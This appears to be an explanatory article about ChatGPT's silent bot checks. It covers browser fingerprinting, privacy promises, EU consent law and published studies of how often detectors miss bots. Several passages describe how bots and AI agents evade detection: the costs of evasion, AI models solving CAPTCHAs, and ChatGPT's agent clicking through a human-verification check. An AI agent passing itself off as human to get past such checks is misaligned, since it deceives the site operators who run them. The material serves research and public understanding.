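On average, a second property can't add more bits than it carries alone, but for an unusual individual it can. Suppose half of all browsers identify themselves as running on Windows, and one in 30 measures text the way a Linux computer does. Counted separately, these two facts add up to about 6 bits. But if only one browser in 100,000 has both, the combination carries nearly 17. A privacy tool that changes one value and leaves the others unchanged can therefore make its user easier to recognise.

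The IP address is probably the most identifying entry in Buchodi's list. If four people share a home connection, its address narrows a billion users down to four, which amounts to about 28 bits of identifying information. Every website receives this address without running a fingerprint program. The fingerprint therefore matters most for people whose address changes or who share it with strangers, such as VPN users and many people on phone networks. It adds little to identifying someone who has logged in, because OpenAI already knows which account is theirs.

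### What studies of fingerprints have found

In 2010 Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, tested about 470,000 browsers that visited a website set up for the study. He found that 83.6% had a fingerprint that no other browser in the sample shared. Fingerprints changed over time, for example when someone updated their browser, but a simple program could often match the new fingerprint to the old one, and 99.1% of its matches were correct.

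Those figures are now mainly of historical interest. Much of the identifying information came from lists of fonts and plug-ins, and browsers now reveal less about these. Eckersley's visitors also came to the site because they were interested in privacy, so their browsers may have been unusual. In 2018 Gómez-Boix, Laperdrix and Baudry found that only 33.6% of about two million fingerprints from an ordinary French website were unique.

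Neither study measured the properties that Buchodi lists, and nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many bits ChatGPT's fingerprint carries. The share of unique fingerprints usually falls as the number of people grows, and ChatGPT has about 500 times as many users as the French study covered. But a fingerprint that isn't unique among a billion people can still be useful, because OpenAI could combine it with the user's city or the time of their last visit.

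There is better recent evidence that companies use fingerprints to follow people. For *The First Early Evidence of the Use of Browser Fingerprinting* (2024), researchers changed a browser's fingerprint and monitored how much advertisers bid to show it ads. The bids and the related web traffic changed, which the researchers took as evidence that advertisers use fingerprints for tracking and targeting. They also looked for signs that companies use fingerprints to restore deleted cookies, but found nothing conclusive.

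In February 2025 Google began allowing its advertising customers to use fingerprinting. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had called the plan irresponsible.

This evidence shows that the kind of data bot checks collect has commercial value, so a company gives something up by promising not to use it for advertising. It doesn't show that data from bot checks reaches advertisers.

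### Whether the program reads prompts

Penligent explains that the three application fields Buchodi names show how far the page has started up. The phrase "React State" in Buchodi's title worried some readers because it could refer more broadly to anything the application holds in memory, including a half-written message.

Penligent found no evidence in Buchodi's post or the companies' documents that the program reads prompts or conversations, and nothing else published shows that it does. Supporting that claim would require finding a field that contains a message, or instructions that copy one.

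One of the three, the data loaded for the part of the application on the screen, could include the title or text of an old conversation when a user reopens it, because React Router lets a website load almost anything this way. It isn't publicly known whether ChatGPT's data does. If the fingerprint program only checks that the data exists, the contents don't matter. Even if it copied them, OpenAI would learn nothing new, because the conversation came from OpenAI's server.

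Under MyNameIsNickT's comment on Hacker News, p-e-w raised a separate worry, writing that many online products continuously collect what users type before they send it, and wondering whether ChatGPT does too. It may do so, because another reader saw autocomplete requests at each key press, and a server normally needs the beginning of a sentence to suggest its ending. If so, OpenAI can receive words that the user later deletes, but through autocomplete and not through the bot checks.

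The Signal Orchestrator's known measures, such as the time between keystrokes, don't amount to a copy of the text.

### What the companies promise

Cloudflare's privacy terms for Turnstile would cover the fingerprint program only if the program is Cloudflare's, which is doubtful. Cloudflare says in the terms that Turnstile processes signals "such as" the IP address, the browser's description of itself and how the browser sets up an encrypted connection. It says it uses these signals solely to detect and block bots, not to identify, profile or target anyone, and that it can't "directly" identify individuals from them. That wording doesn't rule out indirect identification, for example by a website that matches an IP address to a customer's account. The terms don't specify how long Cloudflare keeps the signals.

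Cloudflare is more specific about a feature called Ephemeral IDs, which it announced in September 2024. Turnstile calculates an identifier from the browser's characteristics, without using cookies or other browser storage. This helps a website detect when one device opens hundreds of accounts from hundreds of IP addresses. Payne, Lee and Wolters write in *Introducing Ephemeral IDs* that the identifiers are deliberately "not 100% unique" and that the same visitor gets a different one for each Cloudflare customer. Cloudflare's *Ephemeral IDs* (2026) adds that they expire within a few days.

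Two shops that use Turnstile can't compare identifiers to find the customers they have in common, because Cloudflare gives them different ones. But Cloudflare calculates both identifiers from the same browser's characteristics, so any promise to keep the two visits separate depends on how it chooses to run its system.

OpenAI's European policy, which it updated on 24 August 2026, is broader. OpenAI doesn't mention Sentinel there, but says it collects the user's IP address, browser settings, operating system and device identifiers, and information about "how you interact with our Services". The last phrase could cover typing rhythm, though few readers would guess that. OpenAI says one purpose is to prevent fraud and misuse, and mentions using IP addresses and device identifiers to detect abuse.

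OpenAI doesn't promise to use device information only for security. ChatGPT now shows advertisements to users of its free and cheapest paid plans, and OpenAI may use device information to personalise them if the user consents. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) adds that the company shares limited information with selected marketing partners. Nothing suggests that Sentinel's results reach the advertising system, but OpenAI's general policy doesn't clearly rule this out, whereas Cloudflare's terms for Turnstile clearly rule out using its data for advertising.

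OpenAI also sets no fixed period for keeping this kind of data. It keeps personal data as long as it needs to, and may keep some longer to deal with fraud, even after a user asks for deletion. Europeans have a right to see the personal data a company holds about them, so a request to OpenAI could show whether it keeps Sentinel's results.

A technical limit on the checks themselves would be hard to design. If the browser examined its own properties and sent OpenAI only the answer "probably human", it would reveal almost nothing about the user, but a bot could send the same answer without examining anything. The server collects the detailed values so that it can compare them and detect false ones. The protocol planned by Cloudflare and the browser makers is meant to avoid this problem, but for now ChatGPT's users depend on promises and on the law to enforce them.

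### The EU rule on reading a device

The main European rule on this subject is Article 5(3) of the 2002 ePrivacy Directive, often called the cookie law. It requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device or reads information already there. It exempts storage or access that is needed to carry a communication over a network, or that is "strictly necessary" to provide an online service the user has expressly requested.

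Article 5(3) is separate from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which applies only to personal data. It protects the device itself, so it applies to a screen's width even if a billion people have screens of the same width. The number of bits in a fingerprint can matter under the GDPR but makes little difference under Article 5(3).

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, interprets the rule broadly. According to its *Guidelines 2/2023 on Technical Scope of Art. 5(3) of ePrivacy Directive* (2023), a company gains access to a device when it sends JavaScript that instructs the browser to send information back. This is true no matter who put the information on the device. A computer's working memory counts as storage, however briefly it holds the information. The rule also covers results that a program calculates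 on the device, but only if the program sends them over the network.

On this reading, all three Sentinel programs are probably within the rule:

- The fingerprint program reads the browser's properties, writes to its storage and sends the results to OpenAI. Even the city that OpenAI's server put in the page is in the device's memory when the program reads it.
- The Signal Orchestrator is within the rule if it sends its measurements of the user's behaviour, or anything derived from them, to the server.
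- The proof-of-work program sends 25 fields about the browser, which is enough to bring it within the rule. A bare puzzle would be a closer case, but its solution is also something that a program produces on the device and sends back.

Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023) warned that such a wide interpretation could have unintended consequences. The EDPB changed little in the final version of its guidelines, issued in October 2024. Greenberg Traurig's *Developments in data protection law* explains that EDPB guidelines aren't binding but carry a lot of weight with regulators and courts. Wenning (2024), writing on a mailing list of the web standards body W3C, thought it was not yet clear whether courts would agree that counting a computer's fonts falls under Article 5(3).

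### When a bot check needs consent

The EDPB's guidelines don't cover the exemptions, so they don't settle whether OpenAI has to ask for consent. It doesn't have to if the checks are strictly necessary for a service the user has requested.

Regulators have accepted that some security measures qualify. In 2012 the EDPB's predecessor gave the example of a cookie that detects repeated failed logins, which protects the account's owner.

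On 29 December 2023 the French regulator, the CNIL, fined the payment company NS Cards France €105,000 for several breaches, including using Google's reCAPTCHA bot check without consent. According to the CNIL's *Electronic payment*, this potentially affected all 700,000 of the company's account holders. The check collected information about each user's device and software and sent it to Google for analysis.

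The CNIL's *Deliberation of the Restricted Committee No. SAN-2023-023 of 29 December 2023* (2023) accepted that a company may read a device without consent if the sole purpose is to secure a login for the benefit of users. But reCAPTCHA also let Google analyse the data for other purposes, so it didn't qualify. NS Cards France argued that it was unfair to blame Google's customers for Google's unclear terms. The CNIL replied that the company had chosen to use the tool and was responsible for it. Earlier in 2023, the CNIL had made a similar finding about reCAPTCHA against Cityscoot, a scooter rental firm.

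NS Cards France had tried to fix the problem by asking users for consent before running the check. Companies want the exemption because a bot could decline an optional check and carry on. A company that asks for consent needs another way to deal with visitors who refuse, such as a different kind of test.

OpenAI could argue that its checks differ from reCAPTCHA because, if it wrote Sentinel, the data doesn't have to go to another company for that company's own purposes. It could also argue that the checks benefit users, because bots would otherwise take up the computing power that answers their questions. On this argument, the user has requested a free chatbot that anyone can use without logging in, and that service can't exist without some defence against bots.

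A critic could reply that the user asked for an answer, not a bot check, and that the checks mainly protect OpenAI's budget. Anthropic requires users to log in, which suggests that there are other ways to run a chatbot. The argument based on free access also does little to justify checks on subscribers.

The exemption also has to cover each thing a program does. Proof of work is the easiest to defend because a puzzle needs no facts about the user, but OpenAI would have to explain why the 25 fields are needed. It would also have to justify the fingerprint program keeping a value in the browser between visits. The Signal Orchestrator may be the hardest to defend because it records so much about a person's behaviour, though behaviour may also be the best evidence against bots that run in real browsers. Using any of this data for a second purpose would weaken the case for an exemption, as it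 did for reCAPTCHA.

The same problem could arise with Turnstile. Cloudflare describes its signals as "strictly necessary" for detecting bots, but the legal test is whether they are necessary for the service the user requested. Cloudflare also uses the signals to improve Turnstile, which a regulator might treat as a separate purpose.

In its policy, OpenAI cites its "legitimate interests" as the basis for processing data to prevent abuse when no specific law requires the processing. The GDPR accepts this basis unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh the company's. But legitimate interests aren't among the exemptions in Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, so they can't replace consent for reading information from a user's device.

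The GDPR also gives extra protection to biometric data, which can include the way someone types, when a company uses it to identify a particular person. If OpenAI uses the typing timings only to tell people from scripts, the extra protection probably doesn't apply.

No regulator is known to have ruled on ChatGPT's checks. The Irish authority would normally lead a GDPR case because OpenAI's European company is in Dublin, but a ruling on the checks might come from another country. The law firm Hogan Lovells points out that France's CNIL can act alone in cases about cookies and access to devices.

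### Changes in the UK and the EU

The UK kept its own version of Article 5(3) after leaving the EU, and has since relaxed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives examples of what can be strictly necessary, including preventing or detecting fraud in connection with the service the user requested. This should help companies that run bot checks, but only where the bots are committing fraud. A bot that subscribes to ChatGPT with a stolen card is clearly doing so, but it is less clear that a script commits fraud by copying free answers, even if it pretends to be a person.

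The EU is still negotiating its changes, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal included an exemption for maintaining or restoring the security of a service the user has requested. Such an exemption would strengthen OpenAI's argument, but OpenAI would still have to show that keeping out scrapers is a matter of security and not only of cost.

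On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed on their position, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) reports that their text would allow some measurement of advertising without consent and make websites wait four months after a refusal before asking again. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) says that the member states want to make data easier to use, often at the expense of privacy.

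EU member states were more protective than the Commission on one point. The Commission had proposed that information shouldn't count as personal data for a company that has no realistic way to identify the person. A company holding only fingerprints could have used this to argue that the GDPR didn't apply to it. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states chose to keep the existing definition of personal data.

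None of this is law yet. The member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, which expects to settle its position in February 2027. Every line of the text could change until they agree, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Daten-Omnibus*.

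## How well such checks stop automation

A bot check that doesn't stop bots would be hard to defend as "strictly necessary". Buchodi thinks a bot must run the real ChatGPT page to pass ChatGPT's checks. Critics replied to Nick, the OpenAI employee, that automated software can load the page in a complete browser, and one told him that nothing OpenAI does "can fully prevent automation". Nick had described the aim only as "making abuse meaningfully harder", which a check can achieve even if some bots get through.

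These positions are compatible, since Buchodi is talking about bots that don't run the page and the critics about bots that do. They disagree about how many bot owners would bother to run it, and how often OpenAI would still catch the bots that did. Nobody appears to have published a test of Sentinel on visits known to come from bots, so the best evidence comes from other detectors.

One of the critics had written a browser extension that sends questions to several chatbots through tabs already open in the critic's browser. Because that browser is genuine, its 55 properties should look normal. A person could use such an extension to compare three answers to one question, or to collect thousands of answers. Another commenter doubted that any site could tell good-faith automation from bad. A site probably can't do so from the browser's properties, but the number of questions would often reveal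 a person who is collecting thousands of answers.

### What it costs a bot owner

Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining CAPTCHA* that the idea behind CAPTCHAs was "economic rather than cryptographic". A good test is easy for a person but expensive to automate. Silent checks follow the same logic, because a bot owner will continue as long as an answer is worth more than it costs to get.

If each attempt costs c and a fraction p of attempts succeed, each answer costs c/p on average. A check can raise c or lower p. Catching half of all attempts only doubles the cost of an answer, while catching 99 in 100 multiplies it by 100.

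Making bots run the real page raises c, but perhaps not by much. At one second of processor time per start, a million starts would cost roughly $10. Suppose the browser's memory use raises that to $100. If developers paid OpenAI a tenth of a cent per answer, a million answers would be worth $1,000, and the bot would still pay for itself. Buchodi is right that the application check rules out the cheapest kind of bot, but computing costs alone wouldn't deter a large operator.

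Programmers' time may matter more, because someone has to adapt the bot whenever OpenAI changes the page or the checks. If a repair costs $2,000 in wages, it adds 20 cents to each question for a bot that asks 10,000 questions before the next change, but only 0.02 cents for one that asks 10 million. The checks should therefore work best against small operators, such as a student who would write a script in an afternoon but not maintain it for a year. Whether that removes most abuse depends on what share of automated questions comes from small operators, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed.

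Checks also suit a chatbot better than they suit many other sites. A site operator called MattJ100 reported under MyNameIsNickT's comment that an anti-bot challenge had "helped for a while" before the server collapsed again. Setting up encrypted connections was taking more than half of the server's processor time, and this happens before a visitor reaches any challenge. OpenAI also has to set up a connection for each bot it turns away, but it avoids generating an answer, which takes far more computing.

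### The missing network fields

Buchodi says the network fields expose bots that bypass Cloudflare, but such bots probably never reach the check. A company that relies on Cloudflare to filter its traffic has good reason to refuse traffic that avoids the filter.

A bot's token could still lack the network fields, however. The fingerprint program seems to read Cloudflare's data from the page, so a bot that invented a token without processing the page would lack that data, even if its traffic went through Cloudflare like everyone else's. A weaker version of Buchodi's claim therefore holds, but the network fields would catch the same bots as the application traces and so give OpenAI little extra.

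### How often commercial detectors miss bots

Venugopalan and Shafiq also used the half-million requests they bought from bot services to test two commercial detectors, DataDome and BotD. They gave each service its own secret web address, so they knew that every request to that address came from a bot. Between September and November 2023, DataDome missed 44.56% of the requests and BotD missed 52.93%. The detectors' makers advertised accuracies of 99% and 99.5%. The paper's abstract swaps the two miss rates.

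The test was unusually hard for the bot checks because the researchers chose services that promised undetectable traffic. The bots' task was easy, though, since they only had to load a page to inflate its visitor numbers, while a bot on ChatGPT also has to enter a question and collect the answer. Results varied so much between services that the averages are a poor guide to any particular site. DataDome, for example, missed under 3% of one service's requests and 97% of another's.

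Simpler bots are much easier to catch. Venugopalan and Shafiq cite a 2019 study by Iliou and colleagues, whose software found 97% of simple bots. Of the visitors it flagged, 95% were bots. Its accuracy fell to 55% against bots that altered their fingerprints. These results support both OpenAI's view that checks can remove a lot of abuse and the critics' view that a determined bot owner can often get through.

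Venugopalan and Shafiq then added their own rules for spotting contradictory facts, which nearly halved the number of bots each detector missed. They tried the rules on 2,206 requests from students at their university and wrongly flagged 70 of them, or about 3%. They suspected that some students had been experimenting with tools that disguise a browser.

They also visited the site with two browsers that protect privacy, Brave and Tor, to see whether the detectors would mistake them for bots.

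| | DataDome | BotD |
|---|---|---|
| Bot requests missed | 44.6% | 52.9% |
| Bot requests missed with the added rules | 23.1% | 29.1% |
| Brave requests flagged as bots | 41% | 0% |
| Tor requests flagged as bots | 100% | 0% |

DataDome advertised a false positive rate of 0.01%. About 1% of people use Brave, so if DataDome wrongly flagged 41% of all their requests, Brave alone would raise the rate to about 0.4%, roughly 40 times what DataDome advertised. This estimate is rough because the 41% figure comes from a handful of devices. DataDome began flagging Brave after about ten requests from each device, so the repetition may have contributed.

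BotD flagged no privacy browsers but let more bots through. A company can nearly always catch more bots by treating unusual browsers as suspicious, but this can wrongly flag real users. A detector's miss rate and false positive rate mean little unless the company publishes both, and OpenAI has published neither for Sentinel.

### AI agents in real browsers

Faked fingerprints often exposed the bots in that study. Many AI agents do not need to fake anything, because they run in an ordinary browser on their user's own computer.

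In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website where seven agents and 56 students booked a flight, shopped and wrote in a forum. The agents included OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and its Atlas browser, and each made 1,000 visits. The researchers then trained software to tell the agents from the students and from one another. They scored the software with F1, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 when there are none.

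The software scored 0.82 when it used only facts about the browser, and 0.999 when it used typing, scrolling and pointer movements. People typed more slowly and much less evenly than any of the agents. These results are good evidence that a program like the Signal Orchestrator can catch bots that a fingerprint misses.

But the near-perfect score came from tasks the software had been trained on. When the researchers trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, the score for behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Some of those errors may have been mistaking one agent for another, which wouldn't matter to a site that only needs to identify people. Adding the browser facts brought the score back above 0.93, which supports Sentinel's use of mixed evidence.

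Time is a bigger problem for ChatGPT. The software needed about three minutes of behaviour to reach its best performance, or one minute if it also had the browser facts. Someone may ask ChatGPT a question within ten seconds of opening the page. Sentinel would have to judge that first message on much less evidence, though its judgement could become more certain as the conversation went on.

The students can't represent everyone who types. Wang and colleagues didn't set out to test users of dictation software or screen readers, who seem most likely to be mistaken for software. In the replies to Nick, one commenter argued that a bandaged finger, or an apple in one hand, is enough to change someone's typing rhythm. The commenter was mainly criticising systems that use typing to recognise a particular person, and accepted that telling people from software is easier.

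Wang and colleagues also switched on Cloudflare's free controls for blocking AI bots. The controls fully blocked only one agent, Manus, while the other six finished their tasks. This test didn't cover Turnstile or the bot management that Cloudflare sells to large customers.

Part of the difficulty may be that detectors sort visitors into only two groups, people and bots. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a browser and ran them through four detectors trained to tell people from bots. Three of the detectors each classified between 30.0% and 39.1% of the sessions as human, while the fourth caught them all. When the researchers added "agent" as a third group and trained the software on examples, it missed no agents, even after they made the agents' pointer movements more human-like.

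The perfect result is somewhat suspect because the human sessions came from a public collection of people solving CAPTCHAs, whereas the agents filled in forms, read pages and used menus. The software may have learned to distinguish the tasks, or the ways the two groups were recorded, as well as the visitors. Choudhary and colleagues attribute their success to how automation software operates a browser, not to any sign of an AI thinking, so a change in that software could weaken the method.

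Visible puzzles no longer separate people from software reliably. In *COGNITION* (2025), AI models solved an average of 42.3% of CAPTCHAs at the first attempt. A model with a 42% chance of solving a puzzle has about an 80% chance (1 − 0.58³) of getting in if the site allows three independent attempts. The models solved each of six harder types of puzzle less than 20% of the time.

Some newer models did better. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of puzzle, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90.0%. For eight of the types, the researchers could also check whether a model had reached its answer through a plausible series of clicks and drags. When they required this too, Claude Opus 4.6's score on those types fell from 88.0% to 23.8%, and no model scored above 45.0%.

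So for those models, giving the right answer was much easier than giving it the way a person would. That favours silent checks on behaviour over puzzles. But Song and colleagues wrote their own rules for these checks and didn't try to reproduce a commercial detector. Companies have also released stronger models since, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now.

### What the scrambling is worth after the post

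Under MyNameIsNickT's comment, YetAnotherNick argued that anyone who knows what a browser-based check tests can defeat it. This is true given unlimited time and money, but in practice some parts of Sentinel depend on secrecy much more than others.

A test of screen width loses much of its value once bot owners know about it, because they can prepare an answer. Behaving like a person for several minutes is still slow, even when the bot's owner knows that the site is watching. Cryptographers have long tried to design systems that remain secure when an opponent knows everything except the key. No bot check fully meets that standard, but the parts that take real time or effort to pass come closest.

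OpenAI can also change what it tests by sending different instructions, and can change how much each property counts without altering the program. A bot owner who has read the list of 55 properties still doesn't know which of them caused a refusal.

Changing the checks helps if it costs OpenAI less than it costs bot owners to catch up. According to Cloudflare's *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), bot owners used to have the advantage because they could adapt cheaply to fixed rules. Cloudflare's new system learns from live traffic and produces "disposable rules", which the company says make attacks too expensive to sustain. Cloudflare is selling this system, but its reasoning is sound, since publishing a rule does little harm if the rule is about to expire.

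The scrambling has lost more of its value because Buchodi has explained why the key gives so little protection. It will now mainly delay people who haven't read the post. The Google version that Hearn described should remain more effective after disclosure, because someone who knows how it works still needs a browser environment that produces the right key.

OpenAI is not known to have announced any change to Sentinel since March 2026. It would have little reason to do so, because an announcement would tell bot owners when to examine it again.

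### Whether Buchodi should have published

The best argument against publishing is that the post saved bot owners work. Large operators could already pay someone to study the checks, and may well have done so, but small operators might have given up. Buchodi described the method as well as the results, which reduced the work that most deters small operators. If OpenAI responds with stricter checks, real users may be worse off.

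But without the analysis, users had no practical way to find out what the page collects. OpenAI's privacy policy doesn't mention Sentinel, and its help pages discuss only the visible puzzles. Someone who keeps failing a silent check can now at least guess that a privacy tool is the cause. Regulators and researchers can also ask OpenAI specific questions.

Researchers in this field routinely publish material that bot owners can read. Venugopalan and Shafiq released their detection rules, and Wang and colleagues released all their code and data. Venugopalan and Shafiq think their approach will outlast any particular set of rules because it is hard to "tell a complex lie while keeping the story always straight". But both groups ran their tests on their own websites, while Buchodi described a company's working defences without its agreement.

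Buchodi could have published the list of properties without explaining how the scrambling works. Users would still have learned almost everything that matters to them, but outsiders would have lost one of the main reasons to trust the post, which is that they can follow the method themselves. Showing the method privately to a few independent researchers might have let them check the findings without making it public. There is a strong case for publishing the list and a weaker one for publishing the method. There is no public evidence on whether abuse of ChatGPT rose after the post.

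### Agents that sign their requests

OpenAI's own agents have to get past other companies' bot checks, so OpenAI signs their requests using a system called Web Bot Auth. OpenAI holds a private key and publishes the matching public key on chatgpt.com. The agent's system uses the private key to calculate a signature for each request, and the website checks the signature with the public key. Because only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, the website can distinguish signed requests from messages that falsely claim to come from ChatGPT.

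Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT agent's user-agent*, asked ChatGPT's agent to visit a page on his website and recorded the request. The agent's browser identified itself as ordinary Chrome on a Mac, and Willison at first thought that OpenAI was being dishonest. He then found that the request carried a signature, which covered the address of his site and the page requested and expired after an hour. Someone who stole the signature couldn't have used it on another site or after that hour. Willison called the signature a "rock-solid way" to identify the agent.

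In July 2025, the month before Willison's test, ChatGPT's agent clicked through a Cloudflare check meant to confirm that a visitor was human. If the agent was already signing its requests, Cloudflare may have recognised it and let it in, rather than mistaken it for a person.

Cloudflare now lists ChatGPT's cloud browser as a signed agent and checks its signatures automatically, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. The website's owner can then add a rule that lets the agent through. Akamai, HUMAN and Vercel also check the signatures. A signature lets a site owner treat ChatGPT's agent differently from an unknown bot, but the owner can still block it.

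Signing is voluntary. Wang and colleagues list Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern as agents that didn't take part, and note that participating agents can choose which requests to sign. In their test, Cloudflare's free controls fully blocked only Manus, which was in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots. The researchers think Manus was probably caught because it identified itself. If sites use identification mostly to block agents, the owners of those agents have a good reason to stop identifying them.

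A signature also does not prove that the user is human. It shows which company's system sent a request, but not who asked for it or whether a person will read the result. A thousand signed requests could come from a thousand people or from one person's script. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes how agents act for millions of people while a website can detect only the intermediary.

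A missing signature proves even less, because people's browsers don't normally sign their requests either. A website could ask visitors for a separate credential certifying that they are human, but commenters replying to Nick pointed out that people could sell such credentials or lend them to bots. OpenAI could use signatures to admit agents it trusts to ChatGPT, but it would still need something like Sentinel to check everyone else.
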